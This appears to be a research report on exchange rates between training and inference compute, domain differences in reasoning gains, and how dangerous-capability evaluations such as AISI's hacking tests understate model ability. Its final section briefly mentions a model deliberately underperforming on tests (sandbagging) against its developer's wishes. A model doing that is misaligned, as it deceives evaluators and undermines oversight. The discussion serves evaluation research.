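The inference budget was enough for 27 attempts by the 37-million-parameter model but only one by the 901-million-parameter model. By the 6ND rule, the small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 5, well below the usual 20. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of overtraining on the tasks where the larger model was the baseline.

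The scores are also pass@k, so the recommendation applies when a program can check whether an answer is right. With a vote or an imperfect verifier, the extra attempts would help less, and a small model might not be the best choice. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the advantage of overtrained models but didn't eliminate it. The forecasts for large models, up to 10²⁵ FLOP, extend the curves more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

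### Rates for reasoning models

Developers and users can set how long reasoning models think, which they could not do with earlier chain-of-thought prompting. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published test results to estimate an exchange rate between training and inference compute for these models. It groups the results by training compute and number of tokens generated, averages the ten best scores in each group, and finds how many tokens models at each level of training compute need to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Models at one level needed about 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million.

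Ruiloba Portilla gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference per OOM of training, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. However, 1.6 million is 14 times 111,300, which is 1.16 OOMs, and a rate of 1.4 would require a factor of 25.

Both numbers are based on token counts, but a larger model uses more compute per token. If a tenfold increase in training compute were split equally between parameters and text, the larger models would have 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller ones would then need 14 times the tokens but only about 4.6 times the inference compute, a rate of 0.66. This figure is uncertain because many developers publish neither the size nor the training compute of their models. The estimate also comes from a single score on a single test, and the groups contain models from different companies and years. The result is only precise enough to support a rate of somewhere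 around 1.

Ord's rule of thumb starts from the inference side:

$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pretraining} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of inference}$$

If each order of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference compute is worth 0.7 OOMs of training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would gain 2.8 effective OOMs and perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord took the 0.7 from the middle of a range of 0.5 to 1, based on the work of Jones and of Villalobos and Atkinson. At that rate, one OOM of training compute is worth about 1.4 OOMs of inference compute.

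In a later essay, Ord estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the pretraining compute, a rate of 1.5 OOMs of inference per OOM of pretraining. He also estimates a rate for reinforcement learning (RL). In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times the inference compute raised the score on a math competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The line for RL was half as steep, so an OOM of RL compute was worth half an OOM of inference compute. Together, the two estimates imply that matching 100 times the pretraining compute would take a million times the RL compute. The exchange rate between training and inference compute therefore depends on which stage of training the compute goes into.

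A reader objected that this comparison misses the main purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which further thinking stops helping. If RL mainly makes longer reasoning useful, as Ord also believes, RL compute and inference compute are partly complements. An exchange rate makes sense only if one can replace the other, but a model without the RL training may be unable to use the extra inference compute at all.

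### How the rates compare

| Estimate | Based on | OOMs of inference per OOM of training | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 1.18 | When the network searches one position, or plays perfectly |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sampling, costly checking | 1.45 | After about 1 OOM of training |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sampling, cheap checking | 2 | After about 3 OOMs of training |
| Ord | Rule of thumb from earlier estimates | 1.4 (range 1 to 2) | When a technique reaches its plateau |
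| Ruiloba Portilla | Reasoning models at 70% on GPQA Diamond | 1.4 as stated, 1.16 from the token counts | When more tokens stop raising the score |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord's rule summarizes two of the others and Ruiloba Portilla's estimate measures tokens instead of compute. The remaining evidence comes from a board game, a few sampling experiments and one test of reasoning models. It suggests that, over about one order of magnitude, a developer can replace ten times the training compute with ten to a hundred times the inference compute.

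Experiments by Snell and colleagues show why no single exchange rate can be more precise. With the same model and the same test, replacing training compute with inference compute was favorable on easy questions and practically impossible on the hardest. The average rate for a benchmark therefore depends on its mix of easy and hard questions.

### Where more inference stops helping

An exchange rate is useful only up to the point where more inference compute stops improving results. Ord considers this the main limit on the rule of thumb, since someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) gives an example from setups in which several copies of a model work on a question together. The most heavily scaled setups with an 8-billion-parameter model used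 more compute than a 70-billion-parameter model with a simple chain of thought, but scored below the larger model's 64.3 percent. The researchers had compressed both models to save memory, which may have hurt the smaller one more, and they note that other studies have found small models overtaking large ones.

Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to longer reasoning in every half-year of the data. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. For two models that OpenAI released on the same day, which one gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where an agent deals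 with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each of these estimates comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

The plateau can also move. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and Ord points out that scores were still rising. On most of the tests that Ruiloba Portilla examined, the number of tokens at which models reached their best score grew over time. That analysis covers only single runs, not sampling many answers and choosing one, so it can't show how much a good checker would raise the plateau.

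### Costs that the 2N rule leaves out

Most of these calculations use the 2N rule, which leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones and so fails for long chains of thought. The rule also ignores memory. The model keeps a set of stored numbers for every token, and the chip must fetch them again and again. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include both costs. For an answer of L tokens to a short question, their formula is approximately

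$$\text{cost} \approx 2NL + (r + I)\,S\,L^2$$

where S is the amount the model stores per token, r is the number of times the calculation reuses each stored number, and I is the number of operations the chip could have performed while it fetched one. (These r and I are unrelated to the exchange rate and inference compute above.) Doubling the length of the answer doubles the first term and quadruples the second. For outputs above about 4,000 tokens, they estimate that the second term is 10 to 1,000 times larger than the first.

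This hurts small models most, because they store far more per token relative to their size than large ones do. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters increases storage per token by only 18 percent. The weights of Qwen3-0.6B take up 1.2 gigabytes, but storing 32,000 tokens takes another 3.5 gigabytes. The 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 gigabytes for the same number of tokens.

With these demands included, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that small models are much less efficient than the 2N rule suggests. On problems from AIME, an American math competition, switching to a larger Qwen3 model was a better use of compute than generating longer reasoning or more attempts with a small one, up to about 14 billion parameters. Above that size, longer reasoning or more attempts became the better use. For a family of DeepSeek models, the threshold was 7 billion. Choosing models this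 way reached the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources. The thresholds depend on the chip and on how the model stores earlier tokens. The researchers also found that having a model process only some of those tokens at each step considerably reduces the resources it needs.

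## Why math word problems may overstate the gains available elsewhere

Most of the compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) measured so far come from GSM8K, MATH and competition problems, but people usually care about other work, such as software, medicine or forecasting. There are five reasons to expect smaller gains there:

- Math problems break into steps that build on one another.
- Each has a single short answer, so majority voting is possible.
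- A program can check the answer cheaply, so developers can train models on the problems.
- Plain models at first improved slowly on them with more training compute, which raises the CEG.
- People who introduce a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best.

### A second estimate for chain of thought

Davidson and colleagues estimated the CEG of chain-of-thought prompting twice. The first estimate, for PaLM on GSM8K, was about 9. The second used results from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested Anthropic models of several sizes on eight multiple-choice tests. Davidson and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models without chain of thought. They then found the model size at which this line reaches the 52-billion-parameter model's score with chain of thought.

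| Test | Subject | 175B, direct | 175B, chain of thought | CEG at 52B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.05 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 1.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 1.7 |
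| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 88% | 90% | 1.5 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 96% | 96% | 1.4 |

Apart from AQuA, the results range from 1.2 to 2. The AQuA figure of 0.05, which would equate using chain of thought with cutting training compute to a twentieth, is meaningless. Without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse on AQuA than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted line slopes downward. The formula therefore matches a higher score to a smaller model and counts an improvement as a loss. Chain of thought helped most on AQuA, where it added 15 points at the larger size.

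The HellaSwag figure is also doubtful. Chain of thought has a CEG of 2 on that benchmark at 52 billion parameters, but it lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score by 4.7 points.

The two estimates differ in their models as well as their tests. Google undertrained the largest PaLM model, which flattens the curve of baseline scores against training compute and raises the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). In a better-trained family, baseline scores rise faster with compute, so the same improvement in score is equivalent to less training compute.

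Davidson and colleagues think Anthropic's models were less undertrained, based on the indirect evidence that Lanham and colleagues published long after Hoffmann and colleagues had given better advice on model size. The calculation by Davidson and colleagues also assumes that both sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model would have had less text per parameter, as the largest PaLM did.

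PaLM's results suggest that gains depend on the subject even when the baseline models stay the same. Chain of thought had a CEG of 9 on a commonsense test about sports, but its gains on the other commonsense tests were smaller.

### Steps that build on one another

The best evidence on how the gains vary by subject comes from Sprague and colleagues, who collected 1,218 published comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (which a program could solve by following formal rules), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, chain of thought raised the average score only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent.

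On MMLU, questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output accounted for as much as 95 percent of the total gain from chain of thought. MMLU covers subjects from law to medicine, but an average gain on the whole test can still come almost entirely from its math questions.

To find out why, the researchers had models write a plan for each problem, in the form of a short program for math or a set of logical statements for logic. They then compared three ways of finishing: answering straight from the plan, working through it in writing, and giving it to a Python interpreter or a logic solver. On many of the tests, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one. The interpreter or solver usually did better still. Much of the benefit of chain of thought on math therefore comes from carrying out steps that a tool does more reliably, so the separate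 CEGs of chain of thought and a calculator partly measure the same improvement.

The experiments by Sprague and colleagues also allow a rough CEG for each kind of task, because they include two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took 8.75 times as much compute, and for the smaller one

$$\text{CEG} = 8.75^{\,(\text{points gained from chain of thought})/(\text{points gained from size})}$$

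| Kind of task | 8B, direct | 8B, chain of thought | 70B, direct | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 16.0% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 2,300 |
| Symbolic | 34.8% | 51.6% | 49.0% | 13 |
| Knowledge | 70.1% | 74.1% | 82.4% | 2.0 |
| Soft reasoning | 55.0% | 56.2% | 65.7% | 1.3 |
| Commonsense | 72.9% | 73.4% | 84.2% | 1.1 |

Soft reasoning questions rely on common sense and language but take more than a simple inference. The 2,300 is a long extrapolation, and the data firmly support only a CEG above 8.75 for math. But the last three figures need no extrapolation, and they are close to the 1.2 to 2 calculated from Anthropic's models, so the gains outside math and logic are about the same for two unrelated model families.

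Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's chain of thought at various points and asked for an answer. On the three science tests, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time, so the model could usually give the same answer without any written steps. On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time.

LogiQA is an exception to this pattern. Its questions require logical reasoning, and the written steps often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one point. Breaking a problem into steps helps only if the model usually gets the steps right.

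### A single short answer

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can count, which math problems have but essays lack. Other subjects also have tests with short answers. Voting added 12.2 points to the smallest Minerva model's score on GSM8K and 7.8 points on the science and math part of MMLU, which is multiple choice. The same method works for a multiple-choice exam in history or law.

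Voting is difficult when the test resembles real work. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI systems on German law, mainly with exam cases that require a full written solution. The student or model has to name the relevant rule, define its parts, apply each part to the facts and draw a conclusion, and the grade depends on how well they do all of this. As with other open-ended writing, there are no identical answers to count in a vote.

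Picking the best of several solutions by grading them is also hard. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginner exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. A verifier trained on such grades would inherit much of this disagreement.

Voting on GSM8K answers gave PaLM a compute-equivalent gain of about 4. An estimate of what sampling could do for legal writing should leave out that factor unless there is a good way, other than voting, to choose among the drafts.

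### Answers that a program can check

Checking answers matters even more for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every solution. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did far better than non-reasoning models on OTIS Mock AIME competition problems, but barely better on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that math is easier to train on because a program can grade the answers, and that developers have put more effort into math.

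Models reason differently on math problems and writing tasks. *R2-Write* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the steps in the reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. On MATH problems, the models often checked an answer or went back to try another approach, which helped them reach correct answers. On writing tasks, they mostly set subgoals and rarely checked or went back, and reasoning brought only modest gains. This fits the explanation that training rewards checking where there is a definite answer to check. Checking might also help less with writing, even if models did it, because a story has no single error to find and correct.

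Ease of checking does not reliably predict how much reasoning models improve, though. Epoch AI points out that o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4.5 is a non-reasoning model known for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. Reasoning models showed little improvement on GeoBench, where the task is to work out where a photo was taken, but they did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. A program can easily check GeoBench answers, so difficulty of checking does not explain the small improvement there. Epoch AI suggests that weak image skills may be part of the reason.

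Developers are also trying to remove this limit. OpenAI's 2025 work on the International Mathematical Olympiad included general methods for training models on tasks that are hard to check. If such methods work well, the difference between math and other subjects should shrink.

### Slow progress by plain models

A CEG depends on the slope of the baseline curve as well as on the gain, so the same gain gives a higher CEG on a test where plain models improve slowly with training compute. Comparing the same models' scores on different tests shows how much this matters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for two open-weight reasoning models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long they reason. Training the larger model took almost ten times as many chip-hours. If the difference in training compute is tenfold, the CEG of switching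 the smaller model from low to high effort is 10 raised to the ratio of its gain to the larger model's lead at low effort.

| Test | 20b, low effort | 20b, high effort | 120b, low effort | CEG of high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 5,000,000 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 13,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 170 |
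| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 27 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 8 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 1.5 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 84.9 | 82.6 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

HLE has by far the highest CEG, although its score rose by only 6.7 points. Ten times the training compute added just one point on HLE, so nearly any improvement would give a very large CEG. MMLU's score rose by 4.9 points, but its CEG is only 8. Davidson and colleagues warn about this kind of exaggeration, and here it affects a test that covers many subjects.

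Competition math has a larger compute-equivalent gain than health conversations because thinking longer helps more in math, not because plain models improve more slowly there. Ten times the training compute added about 13 points on both AIME and HealthBench, while thinking longer added 54.6 points on AIME and 2.1 on HealthBench. The Llama results also show similar benefits from training across tasks, with the larger model leading by 9 to 14 points on every kind. The slow progress of plain models makes some math figures absurdly high, but even if extra training compute raised scores equally on every task, math would still have much larger gains than health advice or common sense.

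The slope mattered more for PaLM on GSM8K, where scores rose about four times as fast with chain of thought as with direct answers.

The very high figures in the table are unreliable because they come from extrapolating a line through two models far beyond the larger one. Comparing the scores directly is safer. The smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort on the first four tests, so the CEG there is above roughly 9. It scored slightly lower on MMLU and much lower on HealthBench. The models also differ in design. The smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token, and the larger uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. The baseline is a reasoning model that thinks briefly, so these figures leave out what the reasoning training contributed.

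OpenAI reports that the smaller model, because of its size, does worse on tests that depend more on knowledge. This may be why thinking longer improved HealthBench scores so little, since a model can recheck its arithmetic but can't derive most medical facts by reasoning.

The results for the smaller model don't necessarily apply to the larger one. Which model gains more from extra tokens depends on the benchmark. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more on benchmarks that an Epoch AI index ranks as harder, and suggests that the smaller model can handle the easier ones without many extra tokens.

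### Tests that suit the technique

Several examples in the survey by Davidson and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters outside math. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and ratings. Its CEG was above 3,900 when people judged how well it followed instructions, but OpenAI had trained it directly to score well on such ratings. The CEG was above 130 on a test of common misconceptions and two tests of summarizing, and many other language tests showed no gain.

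Adding text retrieval to a model had a CEG of 43 on one collection of text and almost no effect on two others. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a CEG above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but only about 2 on two other tests. So the highest figure for a technique is a poor guide to its usual effect in any subject.

Published papers don't seem to exaggerate the gains on math itself. When Sprague and colleagues ran their own experiments with 14 models, chain of thought raised the average math score from 22.6 to 50.2 percent, more than twice the average gain in the published papers. Their models and tests differed from those in the papers, so this doesn't rule out some exaggeration. The bias seems to come from the choice of subject. Sprague and colleagues note that many papers that claim to improve "reasoning" test their methods only on math. Their results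 therefore come from the subject where the techniques work best.

### Evidence that the gains are wider

Reasoning models have improved at much more than math. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and plain models on every test for which it had scores. It found essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the tests, and on most of the others the reasoning models scored more than five points higher.

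An improvement in benchmark score doesn't by itself show how large the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is. A five-point improvement has a CEG of 1.8 if plain models gain 20 points from ten times the training compute, but a CEG of 10 if they gain only five. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with definite, easily checked answers, on which reasoning models do best. The share of real work that shows no improvement could therefore be higher than 10 percent.

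The averages from 2024 may also understate what stronger models gain. Across the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested, chain of thought raised soft-reasoning scores by an average of only 2 points. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest, each gained 8.1 points, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5. On a test of assigning people to tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 63.2 to 80.4 percent. Small models may be bad at this kind of reasoning, as the smallest PaLM was at arithmetic.

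Longer tasks leave more room for improvement than GSM8K does. Ord expects extra thinking to help most on tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning or that take people a long time, because its benefits last longer there. Fixing a software bug, for example, can involve reading many files, changing the code and running tests. Thinking longer raised the smaller gpt-oss model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 23 points. But software has automatic tests, so we can't tell from this result whether longer thinking would help as much when nobody can check the answer.

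### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A real gain can look small on a test where the model already scores near the maximum. In experiments by Lanham and colleagues, a 175-billion-parameter model scored 96 percent on ARC Easy without chain of thought, so it could gain at most four points. Chain of thought added 0.8 points, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. It also removed about a fifth of the errors on AQuA, an algebra test, but there the gain was 15.3 points. On LogiQA, it removed only 2 percent of the errors, even though neither score, with or without chain of thought, was near the maximum, so high starting scores don't explain every small gain.

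GSM8K now has the same problem. A technique that removes half of a model's errors adds 30 points on a test where the model scores 40 percent, but only 2.5 points where it scores 95 percent. In principle the CEG corrects for this, because plain models' scores also flatten near the ceiling, but small measurement errors then have a large effect on the CEG. A score of 95 percent on the 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If plain models gain only one point from ten times the training compute, an error of 0.6 points changes the CEG by a factor of 4.

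When models can already do a task, reasoning can even appear to do harm. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on operations with individual characters, such as finding the longest of several strings. Symbolic tasks like these should benefit from written steps, but with one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 percent with thinking mode off and 81.9 percent with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. The paper's explanation is that models could already do these tasks, and long reasoning mainly introduced variations in the format of the answer.

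A test that is too hard can also hide gains. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Sprague and colleagues, who count GPQA as a math test, report that Llama 3.1 70B scored 25.9 percent answering directly and 23.2 percent with chain of thought. Newer models gain clearly from reasoning on GPQA Diamond. A lack of improvement on a test is therefore weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help in that subject if the model was guessing or already near the maximum score.

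### Law, medicine, forecasting and writing

Results from late 2025 and 2026 show that gains can differ as much within a field as between fields. In law, *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) compared thinking and plain versions of Qwen3 on tasks that require working through a hierarchy of legal knowledge. Accuracy was 78.7 percent with thinking and 30.0 percent without it on one task, and 34.0 percent and zero on a harder one. These gains are as large as many in math.

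The gains are much smaller for the written case solutions that Nagl and colleagues collected. Turning on reasoning in an open-weight model added 3.5 to 4.1 points, while the leading commercial models were about 28 points ahead. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge legal answers written by others, falls somewhere in between, and reasoning usually improved the models' judgments. The large gains came on legal tasks with clear steps and a definite answer. Since the small gains also come from law, the form of the task seems to matter more than the subject.

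In medicine, more thinking helps on average but not reliably. *Medmarks* (2026) found that both gpt-oss models did better on its medical tests with high effort than with medium. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested the same models on finding safety problems in patients' medication.

| Model and effort | Overall score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 0.426 |
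| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.334 |

High effort found more of the real problems than medium effort but also raised more false alarms, so the overall score fell. The differences between effort levels are not much larger than the measurement error. The gap between the two models is far larger, which is consistent with the low CEG of extra thinking on HealthBench.

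In forecasting, the Brier score rewards honest uncertainty. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a 90 percent forecast is penalized 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past world events and has models predict what comes next. GPT-5.5 improved with more reasoning effort, mostly between no reasoning and some, and leveled off after the high setting. Without reasoning, its probabilities were extremely poor, though its accuracy suffered less. Much of the gain came from choosing better probabilities, which a math test doesn't measure.

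*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested a scaffold that breaks a forecast into separate factors, using GPT-5.4 on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The scaffold beat a simpler method of thinking and searching at every level of reasoning effort, but its lead was largest at low effort. The scaffold and longer reasoning seem to provide some of the same benefit, so multiplying their separate gains would overstate the total.

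Extra reasoning helps less with estimating unknown quantities. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), reasoning effort made a statistically significant difference for only four of nine models, and not always for the better. The choice of model mattered much more, with typical errors of about 16 to 23 percent for the best models and over 78 percent for some small ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests about what other people know and believe.

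The modest gains in writing reported in *R2-Write* agree with Epoch AI's earlier results on fiction. There is less evidence on writing than on the other fields, partly because stories are much harder to grade than arithmetic.

### Carrying a math figure over to other work

There is no fixed factor for converting a math CEG into a CEG for another field. For the same Llama models, chain of thought has a CEG in the thousands on math and 1.1 on common sense, and a slightly different baseline would change the math figure greatly. A better guide is what limits the model on the new task. A large gain on math makes a large gain on the new task plausible if the model struggles there because it loses track of a long series of steps, and if something can confirm the result. Software tasks and many hacking tests meet both conditions.

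When the model lacks facts or the answer depends on judgment, the measured cases suggest an initial estimate of about 1 to 2 for the CEG of longer reasoning. This range comes from a few model families and mostly from multiple-choice tests. The legal and forecasting results show that it can be too low. It also doesn't apply to other techniques. For example, a search engine supplies facts, so it may help more with general knowledge than with math.

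A math score can also make a small model look closer to a large one than it is. At high effort, the smaller and larger gpt-oss models scored 91.7 and 92.5 percent on AIME, but 42.5 and 57.6 percent on HealthBench. Anyone with two sizes of a model can test both on a new task, with and without the technique. The four resulting scores are better evidence about that task than math results are.

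## How capability evaluations can understate what a model can do

Developers and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into company networks, to decide what precautions to take. A model that fails such a test may still succeed for someone who gives it a better prompt or more time. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs in a test and how it could perform with better elicitation.

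### The argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test measures a model together with a particular prompt, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts.
2. Other people may later use the same model with better ones.
3. These changes can improve the results a lot, and they cost very little compared with training a new model.
4. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

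Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much it can matter. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflow bugs, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. When Google's security researchers ran the same model in a new scaffold for their Naptime project, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

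The people in the second premise include the developer, paying customers and anyone who steals the model's parameters. They may also have techniques that didn't exist at the time of the test. Nobody who tested GPT-3 in 2020 could have known about chain-of-thought prompting, which tripled its GSM8K score two years later.

The third premise is only that gains can be large. Many of the largest gains from prompts and scaffolds were measured on models from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since trained their models to do some of what those methods elicited. So the argument shows that a test score is a lower bound, but the model's true capability could be slightly or far above it.

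Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best elicitation. They are right, but a decision about misuse only needs an estimate of what the people who might misuse the model could get out of it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle provide this estimate if they were better than those people at finding dangerous abilities. They are more worried about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, which might use abilities that no evaluator found or deliberately do badly on the test (sandbagging). Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions may force it to show what it can do, but only on tasks where people have correct solutions.

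### One success in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has only a 9.6 percent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Someone with 500 attempts and a way to check them has a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence against a success rate as high as 20 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of nine. A model with a 1 percent success rate still has a 5 percent chance of failing 300 times in a row.

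Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that a person with 500 attempts would succeed even half the time. The success rate p that gives this person an even chance satisfies (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 1/2, and n failures exclude it when (1 − p)ⁿ = 1/20. This takes

$$n = 500 \times \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 2} \approx 2{,}160$$

failed attempts, or more than four times as many as the attacker makes.

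Testing many similar tasks makes up for some of this. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of 50 tasks, ten attempts per task will produce about five successes on average, but these are easy to dismiss as luck. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts solve it. This standard is sensible for their purpose, comparing generations of models, but a task with a 1 percent success rate would meet it only about once in a thousand sets of five attempts.

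### METR's experiments with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR tried to measure how much ability its testing might miss. It built a series of agents from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them 195 tasks it had not used to develop them. Question answering and reasoning made up 61 percent of the weight, including GPQA questions with web access and rough numerical estimates without web access. Coding and computer administration made up 36 percent, with tasks such as repairing a server or preventing one program from shutting down another. Hacking made up 2 percent, and a single machine learning experiment made up 1 percent.

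METR's basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The researchers then switched to OpenAI's chat format, next added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images, and finally had the model propose eight actions at each step. A reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions chose one of the eight.

| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5% (± 2) |
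| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release | All tools, best of eight actions | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own improvements added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

These results can be roughly converted into training compute. Suppose GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, and that switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the score by 26 points. Then OpenAI's post-training had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10, and METR's 8-point improvement had a CEG of 10^(8/26), or about 2. The 8 points could be due to chance, so the results are also compatible with a CEG of 1, which means no gain.

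METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatic improvements are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The 26 points may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. For some kinds of task, METR also first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve a few examples, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

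Other limits of the experiment suggest that the 8 points understate what a determined team could add. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. The tasks also hardly covered dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for easy gains. An evaluator can also easily get a low score by accident. In this experiment, two publicly available agents, ReAct and AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

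### Token budgets in hacking tests

METR gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point its success rate had stopped rising. More recent models can use far more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported results from hacking tasks that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, or up to 1,000 turns in Irregular's tests. A tool compressed the earlier history so that the models could keep working after reaching their input limit.

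Models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were beyond every model at 10 million tokens but not at 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points, so with a budget of T tokens

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b \log_2 T$$

As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The success rate rises 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss five out of six of the successes seen at 50 million.

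Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. One of the institute's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the test understated their ability mainly because it was too easy.

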